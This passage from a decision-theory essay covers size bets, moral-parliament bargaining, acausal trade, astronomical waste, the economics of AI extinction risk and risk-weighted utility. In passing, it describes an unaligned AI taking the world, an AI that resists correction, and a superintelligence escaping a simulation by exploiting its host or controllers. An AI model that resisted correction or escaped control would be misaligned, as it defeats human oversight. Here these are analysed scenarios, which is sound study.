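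The first size bet passes easily because the two agents already share a belief. It would pass even if they disagreed a great deal, because both gain at any common probability of the large world between about one in a million and 99.4%.

The test relies on a distinction between how likely an agent thinks the large world is and how important it thinks that world is. The distinction seems useful because a new measurement of the universe should change how likely the agent thinks each size is, but gives it no reason to change its size exponent. The statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive an agent's probabilities and utilities together from its choices, and someone might conclude that neither has any meaning outside that derivation. There would then be no fact about whether an agent that bets heavily on the large world thinks it likely or thinks it important. Gilboa and colleagues find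 this view coherent but unhelpful, because economists expect new information to change people's probabilities and not their utilities.

The comparison with fruit fits moral views less well. If there is a true answer to how much a larger population matters, then when a total utilitarian and an average utilitarian bet on the size of the world, at least one of them is mistaken about something that makes the bet attractive, as with Ann and Bill. The test doesn't detect such mistakes because it treats every difference in utility as a difference in taste.

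### A pact between a cautious friend and a reckless one

Size bets also work with risk-seeking agents. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes two friends, Amicus and Vespasian, who are equally likely to end up with 10 gold pieces each or 40 each. Amicus's utility from r gold pieces is √r, and Vespasian's is r². Before they know which outcome they will get, they promise each other that Vespasian will give Amicus 5 pieces if they turn out poor, and that Amicus will give Vespasian 5 if they turn out rich.

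The pact works because an extra gold piece is worth about twice as much to Amicus when he is poor as when he is rich, while to Vespasian it is worth four times as much when he is rich as when he is poor. They could do even better with a larger exchange, where Vespasian gives up all 10 of his pieces if they are poor and receives 11 if they are rich.

| Pact | Expected utility of Amicus | Expected utility of Vespasian |
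|---|---|---|
| None | 4.74 | 850 |
| 5 pieces for 5 | 4.89 | 1,025 |
| 10 pieces for 11 | 4.93 | 1,300.5 |

(The essay gives the first figure as 4.47, apparently because two digits changed places.)

The essay's author thought it was hard to trade with agents as reckless as the AI system in the townhouse story. A commenter replied that the last human could have exploited this recklessness by offering the system a bet: a one-in-seven-billion chance of getting the house, if it agreed to shut down and give back the world when it lost. The system would have preferred this bet because its own plan was less likely to succeed, and the human would almost certainly have won.

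The same commenter pointed out that, under this offer, the loser has no reason to hand over what it owes once the lottery is over, unless something makes it keep its word. Bets on the size of the world have the same problem, because once the size is known, one party has to give up resources and will get nothing further in return. The friends in the story rely on honour, but agents without it would need a court, a deposit held by someone else, or some way of proving in advance that they will keep their word.

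### When every party seeks risk

Most research on risk sharing assumes that people are risk-averse. Under standard assumptions, the best arrangements for them make everyone's holdings rise and fall with the total. In *Optimal sharing, equilibria, and welfare without risk aversion*, Lauzier, Lin and Wang (2024) study groups whose members all have convex utility and agree on the probabilities. They prove that if nobody's holdings can be negative, then for any way of dividing a total, there is a "jackpot" allocation, in which one member takes everything, that every member likes at least as well. If everyone is strictly risk-seeking, only jackpot allocations are Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

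For example, suppose three agents with utility r² have 30 units between them. If they split the units equally, each has a utility of 100. If they draw lots for all 30, each has an expected utility of 900/3 = 300. They could also draw lots with unequal odds, such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which would give them expected utilities of 450, 225 and 225. Whatever the odds, the expected utilities from drawing lots for all 30 units sum to 900, so changing the odds can benefit one agent only by as much as the others lose.

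Lauzier and colleagues also show that when agents trade claims on the total at market prices, any equilibrium is a jackpot allocation. An equilibrium always exists if the agents all have the same preferences. These results require a source of randomness besides the total itself, because risk-seeking agents would want a lottery even if they knew the total exactly.

If the total amount of resources is uncertain, convex agents can bet on it by letting the odds of their lottery depend on the total. An agent with utility r² values a chance q of winning a world of size R at q · R², and an agent with utility r³ values it at q · R³. They therefore bargain over chances of winning just as agents with linear f and size exponents of 2 and 3 would bargain over shares, and the second agent should get better odds in larger worlds. But in the two-world example, they have almost nothing to gain from such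 a bet, because both give the large world nearly all the weight. If they start with equal odds, the agent with utility r² would give up only about a one-in-20-billion chance of winning the large world to be sure of getting the small one.

Few people seem to be risk-seeking at every level of wealth. Lauzier and colleagues cite two experiments that each classified about 10% of participants this way. They also study agents with concave utility who give extra weight to small chances of large gains, as many people seem to do. Under specific assumptions, these agents do best to gamble for the whole total if it is small and to share it in proportion if it is large.

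### Why logarithmic agents settle

Agents with logarithmic utility are at the other extreme. Suppose such an agent has 1 unit and can either have half of 1,000,000 units for certain or try to get all of them. If it fails, it is left with its 1 unit. Since ln 1 = 0, it tries for everything only if its chance of success is above

ln 500,000 / ln 1,000,000 ≈ 0.95

An agent with utility √r, by comparison, would need only about 71%.

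Two agents with logarithmic utility who are about to fight over the million units therefore have a strong reason to divide them instead. If each has an even chance of winning, and the loser is left with 1 unit, each would rather take any guaranteed amount above 1,000 units than fight.

| Utility of both agents | Least that each would accept instead of fighting | Can they settle? |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 1,000 | Yes, with almost everything left to divide |
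| Square root | about 250,000 | Yes, with half left to divide |
| Linear | about 500,000 | They are indifferent unless fighting is costly |
| Square | about 707,000 | No, unless fighting is costly enough |

The weaker side can also expect to do well in a settlement. If one logarithmic agent has a 90% chance of winning, it would still settle for about 251,000 units, and its opponent would settle for about 4. That leaves nearly three-quarters of the total to bargain over.

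The online essay *Even if we lose, we win* gives a smaller example. Two people with logarithmic utility have $10 each, and a coin toss will give one of them another $10. They should agree beforehand that the winner will pay the loser $5. Each then has $15 for certain, whereas without the agreement each person's position would be worth the same to them as a certain $14.14.

### A deal that nobody made

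In 2014, Wei Dai asked whether the different moral views within one person might be committed to a size bet they never made. He started from the moral parliament, a model by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord in which delegates for these views bargain and vote on what the person should do. He later used the same model in his exchange with Christiano.

A simple majority rule would let the delegates of a theory with 51% of the seats decide everything. According to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, the model avoids this by having delegates act as if each option's chance of winning were proportional to its votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. Every vote then seems worth having, so delegates of a theory with few seats can trade influence on some issues for support on the issues they consider most important.

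In Dai's example of a size bet, Tom is a total utilitarian and Eve is an egoist. Both think the universe is equally likely to support about 10^120 computer operations or unimaginably more. Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe is the smaller kind, and Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is the larger. Tom likes these terms because he thinks far more good is at stake in the larger universe, so he would value extra money more there.

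Dai then applied this to a single person. The argument needs four premises:

1. A person who is unsure about morality should decide as a parliament of moral views would, and its delegates can trade influence.
2. Before anyone knew how large the universe was, the delegates who value total welfare would have given up influence in small universes for influence in large ones.
3. Our universe has turned out to be small. The best current estimate is that it can support only a finite number of operations, on the order of 10^120.
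4. The person should now act as if the delegates had made that deal.

So the part of us that values total welfare should have little influence on what we do. In particular, we should care little about astronomical waste, the value lost if most of the universe's resources go unused.

In the two-world example, suppose half of the delegates have linear utility, half have utility r/(r + 1), and the two groups make the first size bet above. There is a 99% chance that the world is small, in which case the linear delegates end up with no influence, even though the person still thinks they are as likely to be right as the others.

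Dai didn't endorse the conclusion. He noticed that he still cared about astronomical waste in our universe and asked whether he should stop. Four years later, in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, he restated the argument and granted that a total utilitarian might have reasons to reject it.

### Who is bound once the size is known?

If Tom and Eve really made their bet, Tom has to pay. He accepted a risk in return for a benefit, and his promise binds him even though he now gets nothing for keeping it.

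The fourth premise is harder to defend, because the delegates never promised anything. We don't usually think people owe what they would have agreed to pay. Someone who would have bought fire insurance last year if they had thought of it doesn't owe an insurer the premium now that the year has passed without a fire.

Some decision theorists would reply that an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before it learned its circumstances. In their standard example, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, you get a much larger sum, but only if the predictor foresaw that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, you would want to be someone who pays, so on this "updateless" view you should pay even after seeing the coin land tails. Someone who accepts this has a reason to accept the fourth premise, since both views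 in the parliament would have preferred the policy with the size bet.

The cases differ somewhat, though. The predictor makes your reward on heads depend on what you would do on tails. In the parliament, the cases are linked because the same person would have followed the same policy in a large universe, and so would have given the total-welfare delegates more influence there. If the larger universe doesn't exist, nobody receives this benefit.

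One proposed solution is to bind people only to the deals their delegates would have made earlier if they had known what is known now. If the delegates had known that the universe was small, the total-welfare side would have had no reason to give up its influence, so it would keep its seats. This preserves our concern for astronomical waste, but it also rules out bets on the universe's size between one person's moral views. In the two-world example, the two views then get expected utilities of 0.34 and about 5,000, when they could have had 0.50 and 9,990. Dai replied to sceptics that if moral views can't trade, a person may choose an option that is worse than some alternative according to every view they find plausible.

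The second premise depends on how little the delegates knew when they made the deal. A universe that can support 10^120 operations is small compared with an unlimited one, but enormous compared with one in which we could never have left the Earth. Delegates who had not yet ruled out either possibility would have had to choose a cutoff, and our universe might be on the total-welfare side of it. Any delegates with convex utility would outbid total utilitarians for the very largest universes, which could leave total utilitarians with middling ones like ours. But if unlimited universes are possible, even a small chance of unlimited value could justify a total utilitarian in giving up influence in every finite universe. Dai's conclusion therefore depends on which state of ignorance counts, and the four premises don't specify that.

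People also change their minds about ethics. Suppose a person learns that the universe is small and later becomes 90% confident in total utilitarianism. If the old deal still holds, the view she now finds most plausible has no influence on what she does. The delegates could try to prevent this by agreeing in advance on what to do after every possible change of mind, but nobody could work out such an agreement. A parliament that made a new decision each time would avoid the problem, but would lose the benefits of trading influence now for influence later.

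It also matters whether both sides could have kept the deal. Someone who discovered that the universe was vast might be unable to devote her whole life to its future, because people who sacrifice too much for a cause often become less useful to it. The total-welfare delegates would then not have received what they were promised and would have had less reason to give up anything in a small universe.

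The size of the universe can still matter despite these objections. A donor who divides her money between present needs and the far future has an ordinary reason to give less to the far future if she learns that it offers less than she thought. But this reason depends on what her money can now achieve, and it need not reduce her concern for the future to almost nothing.

### Trading with other universes

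The size bet would be less hypothetical if universes of many sizes existed. Total utilitarians in small universes could then give up resources there in exchange for other agents promoting total welfare in large universes. *Universes can specialize*, an online essay from April 2026, argues that advanced civilisations may make such exchanges. The universes can't communicate, but a civilisation with enough computing power might simulate other universes to learn what their inhabitants want and whether they would cooperate. This is called acausal cooperation, because neither side can affect the other.

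The essay mainly argues that universes differ in what they are good at producing. Suppose people in one universe want widgets but can make either 10 widgets or 100 diamonds, while people in another want diamonds but can make either 10 diamonds or 100 widgets. If each group makes what it wants, each gets 10. If each makes what the other wants, each gets 100, though in a universe it will never see.

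Size can be an advantage of this kind. The essay suggests that universes that are neither huge nor especially productive may mostly go to people with unusual preferences, such as wanting one entire small universe arranged in a particular way. It also lists deals that agents might make before they know their situation and honour afterwards. One of these, which is close to Dai's deal, gives an agent more power in futures where more is at stake by its own standards. But the author warns that the comparison with a market may be misleading, because the agents might do better if they all maximised a single compromise utility function.

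One commenter asked how anyone benefits from goods that can never reach them. The author accepted that the argument works only for people who care about what happens in other universes. Another commenter objected that nothing we do can change how much agents in other universes produce for us, so everyone does best by producing for their own universe. The author answered that an agent's choice also determines what an accurate simulation of it would show, and that others can use this to decide whether to cooperate. The same reasoning supports paying the predictor, so anyone who rejects it in that case should probably reject it in this one.

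### Would convex agents refuse?

*Even if we lose, we win* applies acausal cooperation to AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity builds an AI that shares human values and a 90% chance that it builds one with unrelated goals. The essay argues that if both AIs have concave utility, each will give the other's values a share of the resources it controls, so human values get about 10% in either case. Its author gave the argument only about 50% credence.

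The essay claims that an AI system with convex utility would not cooperate at all. Without a deal, it already gets either everything or nothing, and no other arrangement with the same average varies more.

This is correct for deals that leave the average unchanged, but a bargain can also raise the average. Let s be the share of a universe that goes to a party's values, with f(s) = √s for people and f(s) = s² for the AI system.

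| Deal | Expected utility for people | Expected utility for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| People get 10% in either case | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| People get 5% if the AI system wins and nothing if they win | 0.20 | 0.91 |

The AI system refuses the first deal but gains from the second, which raises its average share from 90% to 95.5%. People gain too, because they would rather have a 90% chance of a small share than a 10% chance of everything. With a more strongly convex utility, the AI system would offer less. If f(s) = s¹⁰, it would give up at most about 1.2% of each universe it won, even in return for everything in the others.

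*All About Concave and Convex Agents* gives a different reply, that the claim fails if the AI system cares about its total resources across all universes. Suppose many universes exist and the system's counterparts control 90% of them. Their combined share is 90% whether they hold all of most universes or most of every universe, so a risk-seeking system has no reason to prefer one arrangement to the other. It would accept any deal that raised its total. People could offer to take 9% of every universe and give up the rest. The AI system's total would rise to 91%, while people's expected utility would rise from 0.10 to 0.30.

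It is much less certain whether an advanced AI system would make such deals at all. Critics of *Even if we lose, we win* pointed out that nobody has a satisfactory theory of acausal bargaining, and that more sophisticated agents might exploit less sophisticated ones instead of cooperating. The essay itself notes that the 10% chance has to reflect real differences between universes. If people in every universe were drawn to the same mistaken plan for building AI, human values might win in almost no universe, and people would have almost nothing to offer in return.

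## What follows for decisions about the long-run future

People can choose which possible futures to work for, though not how large the world is. How much priority they should give to futures with vast resources depends on how a future's value grows with its resources and on their attitude to risk.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumed that an advanced civilisation could perform 10⁴² computer operations per second with the resources of each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ minds at once, so each century of delay prevents about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. If only biological people are possible and each star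 can support 10 billion of them, delay still prevents more than 10¹³ lives per second.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than about speed, even though these figures seem to make faster technological progress the most valuable thing anyone could work on. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. Reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

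Suppose that humanity's future lasts a billion years if it survives, and every year is equally valuable. Raising the chance of survival from 99% to 100% then adds as much expected value as 10 million extra years.

The size exponent γ makes no difference to this comparison if the size of the world is known. The shape of f matters a little, but safety is more important than speed in every case. The extra percentage point is worth a delay of 20 million years if the value of using a fraction s of the billion years is √s, and 5 million years if it is s².

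Bostrom's stronger claim, that standard utilitarians should put all their efforts into reducing existential risk, depends much more on how utility grows with resources. Suppose humanity has an even chance of going extinct now, and 10³⁸ more people will live if it survives. With linear utility, adding a million lives for certain is only as good as reducing the risk of extinction by one in 10³². Now suppose that 10¹¹ people have already lived, and that a total of n lives has utility n/(n + 10¹¹). Adding the million lives is then as good as reducing the risk by one in 400,000. A person with this utility function might still work on preventing extinction, but would need a reason to think the work noticeably reduced the risk.

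According to Bostrom, the argument works only if people's welfare doesn't count for less because many others exist, and future welfare doesn't count for much less because it comes later. He adds that only a significant part of what matters has to meet the first condition. Suppose that 1% of the value of today's world comes from a part that grows in proportion to population, and the rest never grows. A supercluster with 10²⁸ times as many people would still be worth 10²⁶ times as much as today's world. But if the growing part instead made up 1% of the supercluster's value, the supercluster would be worth only about 1% more than today's world. Whether a part is "significant" enough therefore depends on whether its share is measured in today's world or in the supercluster.

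Bostrom also considers people who think we have obligations only to those who exist now or will exist whatever we do. For them, extinction would be bad mainly because each person alive would lose about 40 years of life. That would be a terrible disaster, but comparable to poverty and disease. The stakes are far higher if some people now alive might survive long enough to share in the resources of space. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%.

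How much people now alive would gain depends on whether one person's utility keeps rising with resources. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with much less money, but thinks future technology could turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers. Anyone who gives priority to people now alive has to balance safety against speed, since faster progress gives those people a better chance of living to see the benefits.

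### Choosing between a small world and a large one

The size exponent γ matters much more when people must choose which possible world to prepare for. Suppose the world holds 1 unit of resources with probability 0.99 and 1,000,000 units with probability 0.01, and a donor can fund one of two projects. The first raises the share of resources that people use well by one percentage point if the world is small, and the second does the same if it is large. With a linear f, the gains in expected utility are 0.99 × 0.01 for the first project and 0.01 × 1,000,000^γ × 0.01 for the second.

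| Size exponent | Gain from the small-world project | Gain from the large-world project | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | Small world, by 99 times |
| 0.25 | 0.0099 | 0.0032 | Small world, by 3 times |
| 0.33 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 | About equal |
| 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.1 | Large world, by 10 times |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 100 | Large world, by about 10,000 times |

Raising γ by 1/6 helps the large-world project as much as multiplying the odds of a large world by ten. Two donors with γ values of 0 and 1 therefore disagree as much as two donors with the same γ whose odds differ by a factor of a million, and better astronomy wouldn't settle their disagreement.

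A donor who is unsure of the exponent can't simply average the results for 0 and 1, because the answer depends on how she scales the two views against each other. With equal credence in each, the large-world project is about 5,000 times better if both views give control of the small world the same value, but the small-world project is about 50 times better if both give control of the large world the same value. A third project that raised the share by half a point in both worlds would avoid much of this problem, because it would do at least half as much good as the better of the other two, whatever the exponent.

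The comparison also assumes that a point of the large world is as easy to influence as a point of the small one. This may be true of preventing extinction, which affects everything that humanity would later control, but other projects might save a fixed amount of resources regardless of the world's size. If one such project in each world saved 0.01 units, the small-world project would be 99 times better at γ = 1 and 99 million times better at γ = 0. The case for focusing on large worlds therefore requires both a high enough exponent and a way to influence more resources when more exist.

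### A risky way to reach abundance

Bostrom's utilitarian reaches vast resources by avoiding existential risk, but in *The Economics of p(doom)*, the only way to reach them quickly is to accept such a risk. An imaginary planner decides on humanity's behalf whether to build transformative AI, meaning systems that do every economically valuable task better than people. If the planner builds it, AI systems take over the most important decisions and annual consumption growth rises from 1.75% to between 5% and 40%, but humanity may go extinct.

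The utility of consumption C at each moment is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ), or ln C if θ = 1

where θ is relative risk aversion. Consumption is a multiple of the minimum that people need to survive, so utility is 0 at that minimum. It is also 0 after extinction. The planner adds up utility over time, discounting later utility at a constant rate.

The paper compares four values of θ and favours those above 1, which match most estimates from people's behaviour. Utility has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1) if θ is above 1, and no ceiling otherwise. The results below assume that AI raises growth to 30% a year and that the planner discounts utility at 3%.

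| θ | Ceiling on utility at each moment | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date if extinction is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | None | Any risk short of certainty | 20 years |
| 1 | None | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 1 | 0.001% | 379 years |

When θ is 0.7, utility eventually grows by 9% a year, faster than the planner discounts it. The future with safe AI therefore has infinite value, and any chance of reaching it justifies the risk of extinction. When θ is 1.5, more consumption can't add much to utility already close to its ceiling, while extinction would take all of it away. Unbounded utility makes this planner more willing to risk extinction, although it gives Bostrom's utilitarian more reason to prevent it.

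The conclusion that a realistic planner would tolerate almost no risk depends as much on how close people already are to the utility ceiling as on the ceiling's existence. The paper's figures fit a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times the survival minimum, which looks more like someone's annual spending in dollars than a multiple of subsistence. With θ = 1.5, utility at that level is already 99.5% of its maximum, so even infinitely fast growth would justify a risk of only 0.36%. If people started at 50 times the minimum instead, the planner would accept an 8.8% risk of immediate extinction, or certain extinction after 82 years, under the same formulas.

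The planner also discounts the future. At 3% a year, utility a thousand years from now counts for about a ten-trillionth as much as utility today, so the planner almost ignores the resources of distant galaxies. The planner must also either build AI now or never build it. If it could wait until AI was safe, then with θ = 1 it would accept a delay of about eight years to remove a 10% risk of extinction. Bostrom's utilitarian, who doesn't discount the future, would accept a delay of about 100 million years.

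Some dangers might emerge only later, such as an AI system that has good goals at first but resists correction when those goals turn out to be flawed. With θ = 1.5, the planner would accept up to a 1.2% chance that this leads to extinction after 50 years, on top of a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction. If the yearly risk of extinction kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never build AI.

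The paper also calculates how much consumption people should give up to make AI safe, assuming that it will exist anyway. With θ = 1, it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Even removing a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction after 50 years would be worth about 25% of consumption.

The paper concludes from these figures that society spends far too little on AI safety research. But the figures are the most it would be worth paying to remove a risk completely, and the right amount to spend also depends on how much each extra dollar reduces the risk.

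*The Economics of p(doom)* is cautious about using one number, θ, for so many purposes. θ measures both how people trade consumption now against consumption later and how much risk they accept. A person might also be more willing to risk their own life than human extinction, since others would survive them. The people who decide whether to build AI may be much less averse to risk than most of those affected.

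### Caution that does not come from curvature

In expected utility theory, an agent can be cautious about a good only if the agent's utility is concave in that good. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives an example in which this seems wrong. Sheila, a birdwatcher, gets the same pleasure from every new species, however many she has already seen. She must choose between a nature reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species and one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Under expected utility theory, she should choose the second, which averages 50, but choosing the first seems rational.

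The philosopher Lara Buchak allows for this choice in her theory of risk-weighted expected utility. For an option whose outcomes, from worst to best, have utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the formula is

REU = u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃) · (u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃) · (u₃ − u₂)

The calculation starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function R of the chance of doing at least that well. R rises continuously from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1. If R(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If R(p) = p^k with k above 1, unlikely improvements count for less, so the agent is cautious. With k = 1.5, the agent values the second reserve only as much as about 35 species for certain.

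This kind of caution reduces the influence of tail scenarios but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. An agent with linear utility and k = 1.5 treats the 1% chance of a large world as if it were 0.1%. If people already use half of each world well, the large-world project is then about 1,000 times better than the small-world one, rather than 10,000 times. The two projects tie only when k is about 3, and an agent that cautious would value Sheila's gamble at 12.5 species.

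Risk weighting can also make some infinite expected values finite. If the chance of a world larger than x is x^(−α), the agent's risk-weighted expected utility is finite whenever γ is below kα, while ordinary expected utility is finite only when γ is below α. With k = 1.5, the St Petersburg game is worth about 4.4 units. But a game that pays 4^n units instead of 2^n still has infinite value, so risk weighting doesn't remove the need for a bound on utility.

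### An argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew applies Buchak's theory to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to improve that future. His example has four possible futures, whose values he measures in years of extraordinarily happy life. The last column shows how much weight each future gets when k = 1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-adjusted weight |
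|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donor can do nothing, give to a fund that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, or give to a foundation that works to end humanity painlessly and raises that probability by the same amount. Either donation changes the probabilities of the other three futures in proportion. According to expected utility theory, giving to the fund is best, since it adds about a billion happy years on average. But with k = 1.5, giving to the foundation is best and giving to the fund is worst.

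The ranking reverses because the long happy future is an unlikely improvement, while the long miserable one is the worst outcome. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one but gets only about a fifth as much weight. The possible misery then outweighs everything good about survival, so reducing the chance of survival looks better than leaving it unchanged.

Pettigrew finds that the conclusion holds for any initial probability of extinction and for donations with much larger or smaller effects, but is less robust to other changes. With k = 1.5, the fund is the better choice if the happy future is three times as good as the miserable one is bad, or if the probability of the miserable future is one in 30 million instead of one in 10 million. The fund also soon becomes the better choice if part of each donation goes to making good futures more likely relative to bad ones. For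 more cautious donors, these numbers would have to change more before the fund became the better choice.

Critics reply that even very cautious people needn't try to end humanity, because they can work directly on preventing a miserable future. The foundation lowers the probabilities of the miserable future and the happy one by the same proportion, about 0.001%. Even with k = 1.5, a donation that shifted this share of the miserable future's probability to mediocre futures would be about 70% more valuable than one to the foundation. This is a good reply if such work is possible, and the example gives no reason to think it would be harder than bringing about a painless extinction.

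Many people will consider it absurd to end humanity over a one-in-ten-million risk and conclude that the argument has a false premise. They might reject Buchak's theory, the view that good and bad lives add up, or the view that only consequences matter. Pettigrew doesn't say which conclusion we should draw. Expected utility theory has disturbing implications here too. With Pettigrew's numbers, raising the probability of the long happy future by one in 100 billion would be better than saving a million people, each with 70 happy years ahead.

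### Taking risks for other people

So far the argument applies only to cautious donors, but Pettigrew extends it to everyone. He imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. Five would risk serious injury to reach the summit and three would not. The leader knows this, but has no time to consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because anyone making a choice that may harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them.

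Buchak proposes a stricter rule, that someone who doesn't know another person's attitude to risk should choose for them as if they had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, since a one-in-a-million chance that a person is that cautious shouldn't determine the choice. He would average the attitudes people have or might have, with extra weight for cautious ones. Because most people seem to be averse to risk, he thinks the average could be cautious enough to favour the foundation, even if the donor is not cautious at all.

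*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* objects that nobody has found a suitable way to combine people's interests when a choice affects who will exist. The climbers exist whether or not they turn back, but most of the people in the long futures will never exist if humanity ends soon. Different policies may also lead to different people with different attitudes to risk.

Respecting people's attitudes to risk can conflict with maximising total welfare even when the same people exist either way. In another of Pettigrew's examples, the first option is a coin toss that gives Ann either 12 or −8 units of welfare, while Bob gets nothing. In the second option, Bob faces the same toss and Ann gets 1 unit for certain. Ann is risk-neutral, so she prefers the toss, which averages 2 units. Bob is slightly cautious, so he prefers getting nothing. Both prefer the first option, but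 total welfare is one unit higher under the second, however the coin lands.

Pettigrew points out that any plausible theory that ranks outcomes by total welfare, including the one longtermists usually accept, would overrule Ann and Bob. This is a fair defence of Buchak's theory, but it weakens the argument from the climbers. A donor who applies people's average caution to the total welfare of the world may still do something that none of them would want.

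### Infinite weight on the best or worst outcome

In Buchak's theory, the weights on an option's outcomes add up to 1. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, models more extreme attitudes to risk by letting R rise to infinity, as −ln(1 − p) does when p approaches 1. The worst outcome then has infinite weight, so an option with a better worst outcome always ranks higher. If the worst outcomes are equally bad, the rule compares the options by their other outcomes and probabilities.

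All three options in Pettigrew's example leave some chance of the long miserable future, so their worst outcomes are the same. But with R(p) = −ln(1 − p), the foundation wins by a much larger margin than before, because the small reduction in the chance of misery counts about 100,000 times as much as the matching reduction in the chance of the happy future. An option that ruled out the miserable future completely, even by guaranteeing extinction, would beat any option that didn't.

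A function such as ln p, which falls to minus infinity as p approaches 0, gives infinite weight to the best outcome instead. If the world might hold a million units, an agent with linear utility and this attitude would always choose the option that gave it the most in that large world, even if the large world had a probability of only 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But an agent with convex utility would stop prioritizing the large world if it became unlikely enough.

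If both the best and the worst outcome have infinite weight, the rule can't rank an option that offers more hope against one that offers more safety. Easwaran considers this gap similar to the one in ordinary expected utility theory when possible gains and losses are both unlimited.

Like Wilkinson, Easwaran compares some options that have no finite expected utility by averaging the differences between their ranked outcomes, but Easwaran's method includes the extremes. It ranks 99% of a world above 1% of it, even when both have infinite expected utility.

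### Influence over far richer universes

In 2014, Wei Dai described a bargain that would give the part of us that values total welfare little influence in a universe as small as ours. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, he describes how that part might instead gain influence over universes with vastly more computing power.

Our universe might be a simulation running inside a universe with more resources than ours. A superintelligence descended from us could use some of our universe's resources to search for such universes and work out how to affect them. It might exploit a flaw in the computer that runs the simulation or in the psychology of whoever controls it. The simulators might also let simulated beings out for moral reasons, or because they want someone to talk to. Even without running a simulation, beings in a richer universe might predict our decisions and act on their predictions.

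Whether it is worth exchanging a share of our universe for a share of a richer one depends on the size exponent. An agent whose utility depends on its share of a universe's resources would have little reason to give up a large share of ours for a tiny share of the richer one.

Dai wants humanity to preserve and improve its philosophical competence before deciding whether to try to influence other universes, so that it can choose well if that ever becomes possible. In particular, he wants AI systems whose philosophical ability grows with their other abilities, and which help users correct their philosophical errors instead of merely deferring to them. Our descendants could otherwise miss a real opportunity, miscalculate its expected value or misjudge how to value the strange beings and processes they might find in other universes, and he thinks no experiment could show that they had made such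 a mistake.

A later reviewer of the essay agreed that people today should not act mainly to affect other universes and thought such negotiations should wait for minds far more capable than ours. The reviewer added, with low to moderate confidence, that becoming philosophically competent might be one of humanity's most important goals.

A natural objection to Dai's proposal is that it is a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands $5 and threatens vast harm. In both cases, a speculative possibility seems to outweigh everything else because its stakes are so large.

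Dai isn't sure whether the objection succeeds. He grants that a solution to Pascal's mugging might also show that we shouldn't try to leave a simulation, but he doesn't think the two cases are similar enough to make this very likely. He wants humanity to reach a position where it can work out what to do, and says he isn't asking anyone to do the equivalent of paying the mugger.

This reply is a stronger defence of his advice than of the search for richer universes. Philosophical competence would probably help humanity use its resources well even if no other universe exists, much as the third project helps in both the small world and the large one. However, a research proposal can have the same structure as a mugger's offer. Suppose a research programme has a one-in-10⁵⁰ chance of giving us influence over 10¹⁰⁰ lives. In expectation it affects 10⁵⁰ lives, so an agent with linear utility would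 fund it before saving anyone alive today. People can avoid this problem by spending no more on philosophical competence than its benefits within our own universe justify.
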